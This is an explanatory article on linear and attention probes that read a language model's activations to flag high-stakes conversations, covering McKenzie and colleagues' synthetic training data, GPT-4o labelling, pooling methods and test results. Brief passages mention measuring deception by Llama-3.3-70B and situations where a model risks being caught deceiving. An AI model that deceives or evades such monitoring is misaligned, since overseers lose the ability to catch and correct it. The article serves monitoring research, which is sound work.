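# Probes for high-stakes situations in language model activations

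## What a stakes probe is and what counts as high stakes

A stakes probe is a small classifier that uses the numbers a language model computes while processing a text to estimate whether the situation in the text could have serious consequences. The probe doesn't change the model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained such probes to monitor conversations with little compute, and later studies have reused their test data and training method.

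A good stakes probe outputs a number near 1 when a nurse asks a chatbot how many millilitres of a sedative to draw up for a 12-kilogram child, and near 0 when a cook asks how many millilitres of vanilla extract go into a double batch of custard. The wording and arithmetic are much the same, but a mistake in the dose could stop the child's breathing, while the cook risks only a spoiled custard.

The same contrast arises when a model acts through software tools. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares a model that issues a tornado warning with one that retrieves last year's energy-consumption figures. The probe should score the retrieval near 0 and the warning near 1, although no one in any of these cases intends harm.

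### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer uses the vectors of that token and the earlier ones to compute an adjustment, which it adds to a running total called the residual stream. The resulting vectors are the model's activations. By the middle of the stack, the vector for a word such as "draw" carries information about both the word and the conversation around it.

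McKenzie and colleagues used the activations at layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. Each token has a vector of 8,192 numbers at that layer, so a 300-token conversation yields about 2.5 million numbers. The model has to compute them anyway to reply.

The simplest probe averages the 300 vectors into a single vector *a* and computes

score = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

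Here *w* is a vector of the same length as *a*, and *w*·*a* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The number *b* shifts this sum up or down, and the sigmoid function σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. With vectors of three numbers instead of 8,192, let *w* = (1, 0.5, 1.5) and *b* = −1. If the nurse's question gives *a* = (0.5, −1, 2), the total is 0.5 − 0.5 + 3 − 1 = 2, and the score is 0.88. If the cook's question gives *a* = (0.4, −0.8, −0.2), the total is −1.3 and the score is 0.21.

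Geometrically, *w* is a direction in activation space, and the score rises as *a* moves along it. This makes the probe linear, so it will miss the difference between high and low stakes if that difference does not lie roughly along one direction.

Training adjusts *w* and *b* until examples labelled high-stakes score high and examples labelled low-stakes score low. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the examples that McKenzie's team used. In a blog post about the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues describe the averaging version as ordinary logistic regression. Their more elaborate probes use a weighted average instead, so that some tokens count more than others.

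The reason to use a probe, rather than ask a second language model whether a conversation is high-stakes, is that a probe needs far less compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that a model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token to process the conversation. Their weighted probe needs about 16 thousand per token on top of what the monitored model has already done, which is a million times fewer.

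A probe is trained to predict the label, so a score of 0.88 at best estimates how likely the labeller would be to call the conversation high-stakes. It does not mean there is an 88 per cent chance that someone gets hurt. Even the estimate of the label is rough, because McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes consistently scored conversations lower than GPT-4o's ratings warranted.

### Grading a probe

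Researchers therefore mostly judge a probe by how well it ranks conversations. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random high-stakes example scores above a random low-stakes one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe scores three high-stakes conversations 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three low-stakes conversations 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Of the nine possible pairings of a high-stakes conversation with a low-stakes one, the high-stakes conversation scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, so a probe that systematically scores too low can still have a high AUROC.

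Anyone who runs a monitor has to pick a threshold and flag whatever scores above it. The false positive rate is the share of low-stakes cases that the probe wrongly flags. The true positive rate is the share of high-stakes cases that it flags, and it means little without the false positive rate. Suppose there are 1,000 low-stakes conversations and 100 high-stakes ones, and the operator can tolerate 10 false alarms, a false positive rate of 1 per cent. The operator lowers the threshold until 10 low-stakes conversations score above it. If 43 high-stakes conversations also score above it, the true positive rate is 43 per cent at a 1 per cent false positive rate.

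The 43 per cent is the actual result for the best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained, and the best language-model monitor in their comparison reached 55 per cent. The probes' mean AUROC, however, was above 0.91, which looks much more reassuring.

A probe can have a high AUROC but a low true positive rate at a low false positive rate, because a few badly misjudged cases can sharply reduce the true positive rate while barely changing the AUROC. Suppose a probe scores 100 low-stakes conversations, placing two above every high-stakes conversation and 98 below every one. Its AUROC is 0.98. But a 1 per cent false positive rate allows only one false alarm, so the threshold must be above at least one of the two misjudged conversations, and the probe therefore misses every high-stakes conversation. Which measure matters more depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes.

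### What counts as high stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define high stakes in several ways. In their abstract, an interaction is high-stakes if the text indicates that it might lead to "significant harm". In the introduction, the criterion is whether the model's actions or outputs could lead to "substantial real-world consequences", with investment and medical advice as examples. The conclusion refers to harm to the user, and the blog post to harm from incorrect outputs. Phil Blandfort, who also co-wrote the first paper, uses a broader definition in a later paper with Graham, *Red-teaming Activation Probes using Prompted LLMs* (2025), which also counts interactions with large potential upsides.

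The wordings disagree about cases that are easy to imagine:

| Wording | Includes | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Might lead to significant harm | Harm to anyone, such as the nurse's patient | A chance of a large gain with nothing to lose |
| The model's outputs or actions could have substantial real-world consequences | Large gains as well as large losses | A danger that nothing the model does can affect |
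| Errors or unintended consequences could significantly harm the user | An investor who may lose his own savings | The nurse's patient, who is not the user |
| Incorrect outputs could cause real harm | A wrong dose | A correct answer that does damage, such as accurate instructions for a poisoner |
| Significant harm or large potential upsides | A founder's one chance at funding | A momentous choice with no clearly better side |

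The wording about harm to the user is surely a mistake, since it would exclude most medical conversations in which the user is a doctor or nurse. The disagreement about gains is more substantive. A founder with one evening to finish a grant application could gain a lot, even though she may not lose anything she already has. Whether a monitor should flag her conversation depends on what the monitor is for.

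McKenzie and colleagues labelled their data by asking GPT-4o to rate how high-stakes each situation was. They told it to use its prior knowledge and gave no definition in the prompt, so the probes learn whatever GPT-4o treats as high-stakes rather than any of the definitions above. Some of its labels are hard to reconcile with a definition based on the model's errors. For example, one training example labelled high-stakes is an angry complaint about negligence at a construction site that makes no request. In Checkervarty's account of the medical test documents, the stakes also do not depend on what the model does with the note. They are the risk of the procedure it describes, such as a cardiac catheterisation on a malformed heart compared with a routine endoscopy.

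A high-stakes interaction is most usefully defined as a conversation whose text indicates that what the model says or does could have serious real-world consequences, which is close to the definition in McKenzie and colleagues' introduction. This covers gains in principle, but the training data lean heavily towards harms. The team had GPT-4o write situations around 17 kinds of impact, including permanent harm, loss of reputation and emergency response, and none of the 17 is expressly a gain. The resulting probes therefore probably don't respond well to situations that involve only possible gains.

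The words "whose text indicates" also matter because they exclude conversations whose high stakes are not evident from the text. If the nurse asks only how to convert 40 milligrams to micrograms, without mentioning the drug or the child, the real stakes are as high as before, but the conversation does not count as high-stakes. A probe that fails to flag it has not made an error.

### Stakes are not misuse

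Misuse, a user's attempt to get help with causing harm, is one of several sources of high stakes, and either can occur without the other. The stakes are high in the nurse's case even though the nurse means well. A man who wants help cheating his brother at a board game intends a minor harm, but hardly anything is at stake. A request for help breaking into a hospital's network involves both misuse and high stakes.

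The distinction between high stakes and misuse matters because they call for different responses. Refusing is often the sensible response to misuse, but refusing the nurse could leave the child worse off. Her question calls for extra care, such as a second check of the figure or human review before anyone acts on it. A misuse filter would correctly let her question through, but it would not flag that the answer needs checking.

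Checkervarty also distinguishes high stakes, which are a property of the situation, from harmfulness, which is a property of the assistant's reply. A reply counts as harmful if following it could plausibly injure a person. Most of Checkervarty's test sets for harmfulness pair each prompt with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores at chance. The stakes label does not depend on whether the assistant complied or refused. A correct answer to the nurse is thus a harmless reply in a high-stakes situation, and a stakes probe's score should not drop because the answer is correct.

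The published test data do not fully separate high stakes from misuse. McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six datasets. One of these, Anthropic HH-RLHF, contains chatbot conversations with harmful requests, and another, Aya Redteaming, consists of prompts that people wrote to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. A probe could get part of its score on these two datasets by recognising bad intentions. The medical reports, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-use records are better evidence of whether a probe detects high stakes.

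### The parts of stakes

"High-stakes" covers several quantities. Severity is how badly a consequence hurts each person it affects. Irreversibility is how hard the consequence is to undo. Number affected is how many people the consequence reaches. Probability is how likely the consequence is, given the information in the text.

The severity of a harm, its probability, the number of people affected and its irreversibility can vary independently. Deleting the only copy of a family's holiday photographs is irreversible, but the harm is mild by most standards and confined to a few people. An hour-long power cut across a city affects a million people but is temporary. Severity, probability and the number of people can be multiplied to give an expected harm. For example, if each of 5,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 risk of a broken arm, one should expect five broken arms. Irreversibility has no obvious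 place in that product, but it affects whether a later correction would help, and therefore whether to ask for confirmation before acting.

McKenzie and colleagues' definitions do not separate these parts, and their "might" and "could" set almost no minimum probability, since nearly any car journey could kill someone. Two of their 17 kinds of impact resemble individual parts. "Permanent harm", with 381 training samples, resembles irreversibility, and "mass impact", with 387, resembles number affected. But examples of both kinds are labelled only as high-stakes or low-stakes, and the probe outputs one number, so a score of 0.9 does not show which part produced it. Other experiments would be needed to find out whether the model represents the parts separately.

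### What it means for a model to "perceive" stakes

Here, a model "perceives" high stakes if a classifier can detect them from the model's activations, whether or not the model experiences anything.

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026) describes a related experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues had the model write stories about characters who felt a given emotion, averaged the activations on those stories, and subtracted the average across all the emotions to get one direction per emotion. They then gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied only the number of milligrams. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that activation along the "afraid" direction, measured just before the reply, rose as the dose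 became life-threatening, while activation along the "calm" direction fell.

The result shows that a linear probe can track what a number means for a person when almost every word stays the same. A stakes probe would have to do something similar in the nurse and cook examples. But these were emotion probes, so the result does not show that Claude represents stakes as such. Sofroniew and colleagues also state that such emotion representations do not imply subjective experience.

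The model also does not have to represent the danger as its own. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) makes this point about fear, which a model can represent while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. Similarly, activations can encode that a child is in danger even though nothing is at stake for the model. McKenzie and colleagues treat situations that are high-stakes for the AI itself, such as when it risks being caught in a deception, as a separate target for future probes.

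A working probe shows that the activations contain information about the stakes in a form a simple classifier can pick up, but it does not establish whether the model's replies depend on that information. Testing this requires changing the activations and seeing whether the replies change as well.

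## How the examples are written and labelled and the probe is trained

Training a probe requires examples whose stakes are already known, but real conversations are not labelled. Most are also low-stakes, and the high-stakes ones, such as a nurse's question about a sedative, are often private. Developers therefore usually have a language model write the examples. Checkervarty describes the training data for activation probes as almost always synthetic.

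McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o at nearly every stage. They first asked it directly for high- and low-stakes messages, but these relied too much on particular words, so a probe trained on them could have learned to detect the words instead of the stakes. The team then split the work into steps. GPT-4o wrote situations, turned each one into a message, and rated the messages, and the team then filtered them.

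### From a situation to a message

GPT-4o wrote the situations in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. Each prompt specified a topic, a user role and an impact factor, which is how the stakes of the two situations should differ. The topics range from household chores to military espionage, and the roles include consumers, teachers and hackers.

Some of the 17 impact factors are consequences, such as "financial consequences", and others are reasons somebody might decide badly, such as "vague or incomplete information" or "stress-induced misjudgment". The team's counts by impact factor add up to only 6,577 of the 8,000 examples, so the factor is apparently unknown for the rest, which matters to anyone using the factors to look for separate dimensions of stakes.

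In one request the topic was the environment, the roles were teachers and students, and the impact factor was permanent harm. The prompt asked for realistic situations of similar length, in no more than 300 words. In GPT-4o's high-stakes situation, illegal discharges are polluting the coast. Government officials see the evidence and quickly stop the discharges, and the students realise that the pollution could have damaged the marine environment irreversibly. In the low-stakes situation, a science teacher runs a school composting project. When fewer students take part, the class decides to sell vegetables grown with the compost, and enthusiasm returns.

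Because the topic and roles are the same, a probe can't separate this pair by whether a text is about the environment or mentions students. But GPT-4o included wording that reveals the labels. The coastal story ends with the words "irreversible damage", while the compost story includes the phrase "the stakes were relatively low". A probe trained on the stories could simply learn to detect these phrases.

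The probe receives only messages based on the stories. GPT-4o was given both stories in a pair and wrote, for each, a message that someone in that situation might send to a chatbot. For the coast and compost pair, it had to write each message as a question in English from a user who sounds vulnerable, for example pleading or anxious. It also had to make the two messages as similar as possible while staying true to the situations, and to answer "refuse" if the request made no sense. A pair that follows these instructions might be "Please, is there anything we can still do to stop the dumping before the bay is ruined?" and "Please, is there anything we can still do to get people composting before the project fails?"

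The team varied four properties of the messages:

| Property | Number of examples |
|---|---|
| Tone | Casual 2,295; overly polite 2,033; vulnerable 1,851; angry 1,821 |
| Language | English 4,862; Hindi 1,078; German 1,052; French 1,008 |
| Length | Very short (about 20 words) 2,940; short (50) 2,359; medium (100) 1,664; long (200) 1,037 |
| Style | Third person 1,924; a character's perspective 1,680; question 1,518; response to the situation 1,501; prompt to a language model 1,377 |

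People in serious trouble often sound anxious, so a probe could score well by detecting anxiety if only the high-stakes messages sounded anxious. Giving both messages in a pair the same tone removes that shortcut. The dataset does contain highly emotional low-stakes messages, including one in which an angry writer demands an end to a "pointless debate about where to have dinner".

To check whether the four properties still mattered, McKenzie's team trained probes on one variant and tested them on another, for instance training on casual messages and testing on angry ones. None of the properties significantly affected accuracy. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on tone or length, although GPT-4o wrote all of the messages, so they may share other features that the team didn't vary.

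Only about 36 per cent of the examples are questions or prompts to a language model. Many of the others describe or react to something, like the complaint about the construction site. The labels therefore mostly reflect how serious the described situation is, and much less how a chatbot's answer could affect it.

### Ratings and the missing middle

GPT-4o then gave a short reason for each message and rated the message's stakes and its own confidence, both from 1 to 10. McKenzie and colleagues discarded every message with a stakes rating of 4 to 7 or a confidence rating below 8. They labelled the remaining messages low-stakes if the stakes rating was 1 to 3 and high-stakes if it was 8 to 10.

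The rating depends only on the message, not on the situation behind it. GPT-4o would presumably rate the plea about the bay high and the plea about compost low. But if the coastal message had been "Who should we write to about this?", GPT-4o might have rated it 5, and the team would have dropped it. This fits the definition of a high-stakes interaction, which requires the text itself to indicate the stakes.

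Dropping the messages with middle ratings makes the labels more reliable, since people will agree more often on whether a message is a 2 or a 9 than on whether it is a 5 or a 6. It also makes the task easier. Suppose GPT-4o rates four messages 2, 5, 6 and 9, and a probe scores them 0.1, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9. If the messages rated 6 and 9 count as high-stakes, the probe ranks three of the four high–low pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.75. Without the messages rated 5 and 6, the AUROC rises to 1, although the probe hasn't changed.

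The team filtered the test data in the same way, so their results describe only fairly clear cases. (They give the confidence cut-off for the test data as 6 in one place and 8 in another. A cut-off of 6 would leave in somewhat more doubtful examples.)

A deployed monitor also has to handle cases in the middle of the scale, such as a tenant asking whether he can stop paying rent until the landlord repairs the boiler. He might lose his home, or he might only get a stern letter. The probe will score his question, but it was not trained on examples of this kind. Its boundary between the classes is also somewhat arbitrary, because any cutoff between 3 and 8 would give the training examples the same labels. An operator who wants to flag everything rated 6 or higher would need to choose the threshold using new, unfiltered examples.

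### How much the words alone give away

McKenzie and colleagues trained a bag-of-words classifier on their messages to find the words that predicted the label. This kind of classifier counts the words in a text, ignores their order, and adds up a learned weight for each word, so it can't distinguish "the pills are safe but the stairs are not" from "the stairs are safe but the pills are not".

They report that they then removed the messages containing the most confounding words. In their blog post, McKenzie and colleagues describe the filter slightly differently, as removing the classifier's most confident predictions. The two rules would remove different messages. For example, a message with both "emergency" and "minor" contains confounding words, but the classifier may be unsure about it because one suggests high stakes and the other low stakes.

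The bag-of-words classifier labelled 88.9 per cent of the training data correctly, when guessing would get about half. The most predictive words for high stakes included "safety", "risking", "crisis" and "emergency". Those for low stakes included "minor", "simple", "delightful" and "whiskers". A word like "emergency" is a reasonable though unreliable clue. "Whiskers" is predictive only by accident, because pets are one of the topics and GPT-4o presumably wrote many cheerful messages about cats. The word could also appear in a high-stakes message, such as one about a poisoned cat.

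It is unclear whether the team measured the 88.9 per cent figure before or after removing messages. If they measured it on the classifier's training messages, some of it may be memorisation, because a classifier with a weight for each of thousands of words can fit 8,000 short texts quite closely. Still, vocabulary clearly predicts most of the labels, so the probes' AUROC of more than 0.99 on synthetic test examples is weak evidence that they detect stakes.

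A second word-based classifier provides a better test. The team trained it on the same synthetic data, this time giving more weight to words that are rare across the dataset. It did far worse than their attention probe on the six test datasets, so the probe must have learned more than a list of words.

The probe may not have learned to detect stakes, though. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, so a probe that responds to "emergency" will probably also respond to "catastrophe" and the German "Notfall", even if it saw only the English word "emergency" in training. Such a probe would work much better on new texts than a word list, but it would still detect little more than alarming language. Testing whether a probe detects stakes or alarming language requires examples with only one of the two, such as a calm question about a sedative or a frantic one about making custard.

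### Do people agree with GPT-4o?

Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, a probe that copied its mistakes would score higher in testing. McKenzie and colleagues therefore compared some of the labels with human judgement. The project's main contributors, who are also authors on the paper, rated 20 samples from each of the six test datasets on the same scale from 1 to 10, with two people rating each sample. To compute agreement, the team split the ratings into high and low at a threshold of 5.

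The 20 appears to be the number per rater. An agreement rate of 58.33 per cent between two raters, for instance, could be 14 of 24 samples, but 58.33 per cent of 20 isn't a whole number.

| Dataset | Agreement between raters | Agreement between raters and GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 80.0% | 88.6% |
| MT Samples (medical reports) | 85.0% | 93.2% |
| MTS Dialog (doctor–patient dialogues) | 78.4% | 83.8% |
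| ToolACE (tool use) | 79.5% | 87.2% |
| Aya Redteaming | 58.3% | 75.0% |
| Mental Health (social media posts) | 84.6% | 92.3% |
| Overall | 77.6% | 86.7% |

Aya Redteaming is lowest on both measures. McKenzie and colleagues say that many of its prompts depend on cultural background knowledge. The 95 per cent interval for agreement between raters runs from about 37 to 80 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected if two people each called half the samples high-stakes at random. So it is hard to tell whether the raters had any shared idea of what high stakes meant in these prompts.

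The raters agreed with GPT-4o more than with each other, which is roughly what one should expect if GPT-4o's labels are close to the raters' common view and each rater occasionally departs from it. Suppose each rater independently disagrees with GPT-4o on 13.3 per cent of samples. Two raters then agree with each other when both match GPT-4o or both differ from it, which happens with probability 0.867² + 0.133² ≈ 0.77, close to the observed 0.776. If the raters had shared some notion of stakes that GPT-4o lacked, they would have tended to disagree with it on the same samples, and would have agreed with each other more often than that.

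This is encouraging, but the raters had worked together on the project and had presumably discussed what "high-stakes" should mean. Nurses or bankers might agree with each other but not with the raters or GPT-4o. The samples also came from the filtered datasets, which kept only conversations that GPT-4o had given an extreme rating with fairly high stated confidence. Agreement would probably be lower on unfiltered conversations. The check also did not cover the synthetic examples used to train the probes.

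McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may only replicate GPT-4o's interpretation of high stakes. They still consider the approach valid because of the agreement with human raters and because GPT-4o's stakes ratings correlate with some dangerous behaviours that other researchers had identified independently.

The evidence for the second reason is mixed. The team compared the ratings with measures of deception by Llama-3.3-70B on several existing datasets. Deception clearly rose with the stakes in two kinds of test, showed no clear relationship in two others, and fell in one. The team calls these results very unclear. Even a consistent correlation would mainly show that the ratings are useful for finding deception, not that they measure stakes correctly. The human check supports the ratings better, at least for clear cases.

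### From token scores to one score

A probe trained on the labelled messages learns a direction *w*. For each token *i*, it multiplies the activation vector *a*ᵢ by *w* to get a token score *z*ᵢ = *w*·*a*ᵢ, then pools the scores of all *n* tokens into one. The simplest probe averages the vectors before multiplying by *w*, which gives the same result as averaging the token scores.

McKenzie and colleagues tried six ways of pooling. The last two columns of the table show each one applied to an example text of three tokens with scores 3, −1 and −1, where only the first token, perhaps "sedative", points to high stakes. The probabilities come from the sigmoid function σ, with the constant *b* set to zero.

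| Pooling | Formula for the pooled score | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*z*₁ + … + *z*ₙ) / *n* | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Max | max(*z*₁, …, *z*ₙ) | 3 | 0.95 |
| Last token | *z*ₙ | −1 | 0.27 |
| Max of rolling means | The largest average of *k* consecutive token scores: maxᵢ (*z*ᵢ + … + *z*ᵢ₊ₖ₋₁) / *k* | 1 (with *k* = 2) | 0.73 |
| Softmax | Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = e^(*z*ᵢ/φ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/φ) | 1.11 (with φ = 5) | 0.75 |
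| Attention | Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*z*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = e^(*q*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*q*ⱼ) | 2.15 | 0.90 |

The same three token scores give probabilities from 0.27 to 0.95, depending on the pooling method. Max pooling uses only the highest-scoring token. The rolling version gives a high probability only when a whole stretch of tokens scores high. In the experiments, that stretch was 40 tokens long.

Softmax pooling is a compromise between the mean and the maximum. The weights *p*ᵢ add up to 1, and tokens with higher scores get more weight. The temperature φ controls how much more. A very high temperature makes the weights almost equal, which gives roughly the mean, and a temperature near zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring token. The team used a temperature of 5.

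A softmax probe gives a token more weight only if the token indicates high stakes. An attention probe removes this restriction by learning a second direction, *u*, and giving each token an attention score *q*ᵢ = *u*·*a*ᵢ. This score determines how much weight the token gets, while *z*ᵢ determines whether the token pushes the result towards high or low stakes.

Suppose the three tokens have attention scores of 2, 0 and 0. Since e² ≈ 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the exponentials add up to 9.39, and the weights are 7.39/9.39 ≈ 0.787 for the first token and 1/9.39 ≈ 0.107 for each of the others. The pooled score is

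0.787 × 3 + 0.107 × (−1) + 0.107 × (−1) ≈ 2.15,

and σ(2.15) ≈ 0.90. Plain averaging gives the first token a weight of only one third, for a pooled score of 0.33 and a probability of 0.58.

Attention scores can also reduce the weight of the alarming token. If they are 0, 2 and 0, the second token gets most of the weight. The pooled score falls to −0.57 and the probability to 0.36, even though "sedative" has the same token score as before. In one of the team's real examples, "money" and "launder" get both high token scores and high attention scores, and the probe classifies the text as high-stakes.

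On the test datasets, the attention, softmax and mean probes did best. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this is because judging the stakes often requires context from every token. That would plausibly explain why max pooling did worse, but it is more surprising that last-token pooling did too. The last token's activations can draw on all the text before it, so in principle they could contain everything the probe needs. Apparently they don't contain the information about stakes, at least not in a form that a linear probe can use.

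The probes are small enough to train with little compute. The attention probe consists of two directions with 8,192 numbers each, and the mean probe has one such direction. Once the activations had been computed, training took at most two hours on a single graphics processor. Generating the whole dataset with GPT-4o took about three hours.

A mean probe has 8,192 adjustable parameters, more than the 8,000 messages it is trained on, so it could in principle fit almost any labelling of them, including a random one. Its accuracy on those messages is therefore very weak evidence of how well it will classify new ones, and every design choice has to be based on examples kept out of training.

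### Why layer 31

McKenzie and colleagues chose which of Llama-3.3-70B's 80 layers to read by five-fold cross-validation on the synthetic training set. They divided the examples into five parts, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. They then compared the layers by their average accuracy.

The mean probe's accuracy rises up to layer 30 and then declines slowly. The team used layer 31 because it had performed best in earlier cross-validation with an early probe design. Because the decline is slow, being one layer past the peak is unlikely to matter much.

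The shape of the curve is plausible, because the earliest layers have done little to combine words into a description of the situation, and the last ones mostly predict the next token. But the curve shows only where a linear probe can best predict the labels. The model may compute something about the stakes in earlier layers, in a form that the probe misses.

Because the layer was chosen using synthetic data, the test conversations had no influence on the choice. But the chosen layer is the one that best separates GPT-4o's messages, which include telltale vocabulary, and a different layer might do better on messages that people wrote.

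## Tests on real conversations

McKenzie and colleagues tested their probes on six existing datasets to see how well the probes work on texts from other sources. The texts were rated and filtered in the same way as the training messages, and the team then kept equal numbers of high- and low-stakes examples.

| Dataset | Contents | Kind of stakes | Development examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
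| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations between people and a language model, with harmful requests | Harm to others | 1,028 | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Single prompts written to elicit harmful behaviour | Various | None | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Machine-written records of a model using software tools | Various | 328 | 734 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | Medical | 278 | 604 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts, many about mental health conditions | Harm to others, political | None | 540 |
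| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | Medical | 274 | 86 |

Only Anthropic HH-RLHF consists of real conversations between people and a language model. ToolACE is synthetic, although it did not come from the team's own pipeline. The doctors who dictated the medical reports and the people who wrote the posts were not addressing a chatbot. So the datasets test whether a probe works on unfamiliar texts, most of them written by people, but none of the datasets is a sample of what a deployed chatbot receives.

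The team used the development examples while designing the probes and choosing prompts for the language models used for comparison. Aya Redteaming and Mental Health have no development examples, so they are the cleanest tests.

MTS Dialog has only 86 test examples, 43 of each class, so an AUROC of 0.90 on it would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.83 to 0.97 by the usual approximation. For Anthropic HH-RLHF, the interval would be about 0.89 to 0.91. The main result is a mean over datasets, so one MTS Dialog conversation affects it about 35 times as much as one from Anthropic HH-RLHF.

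### How different the texts are

McKenzie and colleagues measured the distribution shift between the synthetic data and each test set in three ways:

| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Vocabulary divergence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic test examples | 99 | 0.02 | 10.4 |
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | 276 | 1.77 | 6.3 |
| Aya Redteaming | 23 | 0.82 | 15.0 |
| ToolACE | 804 | 2.11 | 7.1 |
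| MT Samples | 785 | 1.76 | 8.3 |
| Mental Health | 170 | 1.81 | 13.2 |
| MTS Dialog | 328 | 2.50 | 6.0 |

The vocabulary divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, calculated over the 5,000 most frequent tokens. If *P*(*t*) is the share of the test text made up by token *t*, and *Q*(*t*) is its share of the training text, the divergence is

Σₜ *P*(*t*) · ln(*P*(*t*) / *Q*(*t*)).

It is zero if every token makes up the same share of both datasets. A token that makes up 2 per cent of the medical reports but only 0.1 per cent of the training messages adds 0.02 × ln 20 ≈ 0.06.

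Part of the divergence probably comes from the mix of languages, since only about 61 per cent of the training examples are in English. If an English test set used every word as often as the English training messages do, each word would be 0.61 times as common in the full training data as in the test set, and the divergence would be ln(1/0.61) ≈ 0.5. This assumes that the languages share no tokens and that the messages are equally long. A divergence of 1.8 therefore overstates how much the English text differs. Aya Redteaming may have the lowest divergence partly because it is also multilingual.

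Perplexity measures how hard it is for Llama-3.3-70B to predict each token from the ones before it. A perplexity of 6 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Four of the test sets are easier to predict than the synthetic messages. Mental Health and Aya Redteaming are harder, as might be expected, since the Mental Health posts are informal and the Aya Redteaming prompts average 23 tokens, which gives the model little context.

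These figures show clearly that the texts differ, but they don't measure whether high stakes are expressed the same way in both, which matters most for a probe's performance. A training message about a dangerous operation will often sound worried, while a surgeon's report on one may be calm and end with the patient doing well. Even if the two had the same length and perplexity, a probe that had learned to detect worry would miss the high stakes in the report.

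### How much of the success lies beyond misuse

The attention probe's mean AUROC over the six test sets is 0.916, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic test examples. Given one high-stakes and one low-stakes example, it ranks them in the wrong order about 8 times in 100, compared with less than once in 100 on the synthetic data. The drop is large, but the result is still good for a probe whose training data contain no tool use or multi-turn conversations.

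A probe could reach a mean of 0.916 mostly by recognising people who want to do harm, so it helps to separate the datasets with harmful requests from those without.

| Dataset | Harmful requests | How the probes did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Yes | AUROC of 0.95, roughly level with the language-model monitors |
| Aya Redteaming | Yes | AUROC of 0.90, well above every monitor except Llama-3.3-70B |
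| MT Samples | No | Roughly level with the monitors |
| MTS Dialog | No | Roughly level with the monitors |
| ToolACE | No | Roughly level with the monitors |
| Mental Health | No | Below almost every monitor |

The mean AUROC across the six datasets is 0.916, and the two datasets with harmful requests have AUROCs of 0.95 and 0.90. If all three figures belong to the same probe, it averages about 0.91 on the other four datasets, compared with 0.925 on those two. The probe therefore does almost as well where there is hardly any misuse to detect, so misuse alone can't explain most of its success. Mental Health probably lowers the 0.91 average, in which case the medical and tool-use datasets average somewhat more.

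The tests on the medical datasets are the most convincing. Every text in these datasets is about medicine, so a probe can't do well just by recognising the topic. It has to rank a report on a dangerous procedure above a report on a routine one.

The probe may detect high stakes in a fairly simple way. In the doctor–patient conversations, McKenzie and colleagues found that max pooling, which uses only the highest-scoring token, did nearly as well as the best probes. They suggest that the stakes there may depend on specific words. If a patient mentions crushing chest pain, for example, a probe can flag the conversation from those words alone, without estimating what would follow from a wrong answer. This is still useful for monitoring, but it is much stronger evidence that the probe recognises serious conditions than that it tracks the consequences of what a model says.

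Of the six datasets, ToolACE comes closest to testing a model that acts on its own, such as one that issues a tornado warning. The probes did roughly as well on it as the language models, but they missed many high-stakes examples whose stakes depend on where the model is deployed. ToolACE's records are machine-written, so the six datasets provide no evidence on real tool use.

The results on the two datasets with harmful requests are harder to interpret. None of the baselines is a misuse detector, so there is no way to tell how close one would come to the 0.95 on Anthropic HH-RLHF.

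The probe scores 0.90 on Aya Redteaming, which is odd because human raters hardly agreed on those prompts. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that judgements of stakes may vary between language models, since the only methods that scored well were the probes and the prompted monitor, all based on Llama-3.3-70B. If so, part of the 0.90 reflects a similarity between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, and the same probe might score much lower against labels from people with the relevant cultural knowledge.

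### The weak result on mental health posts

Mental Health shows the opposite pattern. The raters mostly agreed with each other and with GPT-4o, yet the probes did worse than every language-model baseline, except that the softmax probe beat a finetuned Llama-3.2-1B. McKenzie and colleagues say they do not know why the probes did worse. Elsewhere they describe typical errors, such as false alarms on very short posts, but these do not explain why other classifiers did better on the same posts.

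A gap in the training data is a more plausible explanation than unclear labels, since people agreed well with the labels. The paper notes that the synthetic data do not cover psychological harm as a domain, although 442 of the examples are about emotional or cognitive vulnerability. But nearly all the language models finetuned on the same synthetic data did better on the posts than the probes did, so the data contained enough for those models to learn something that carried over.

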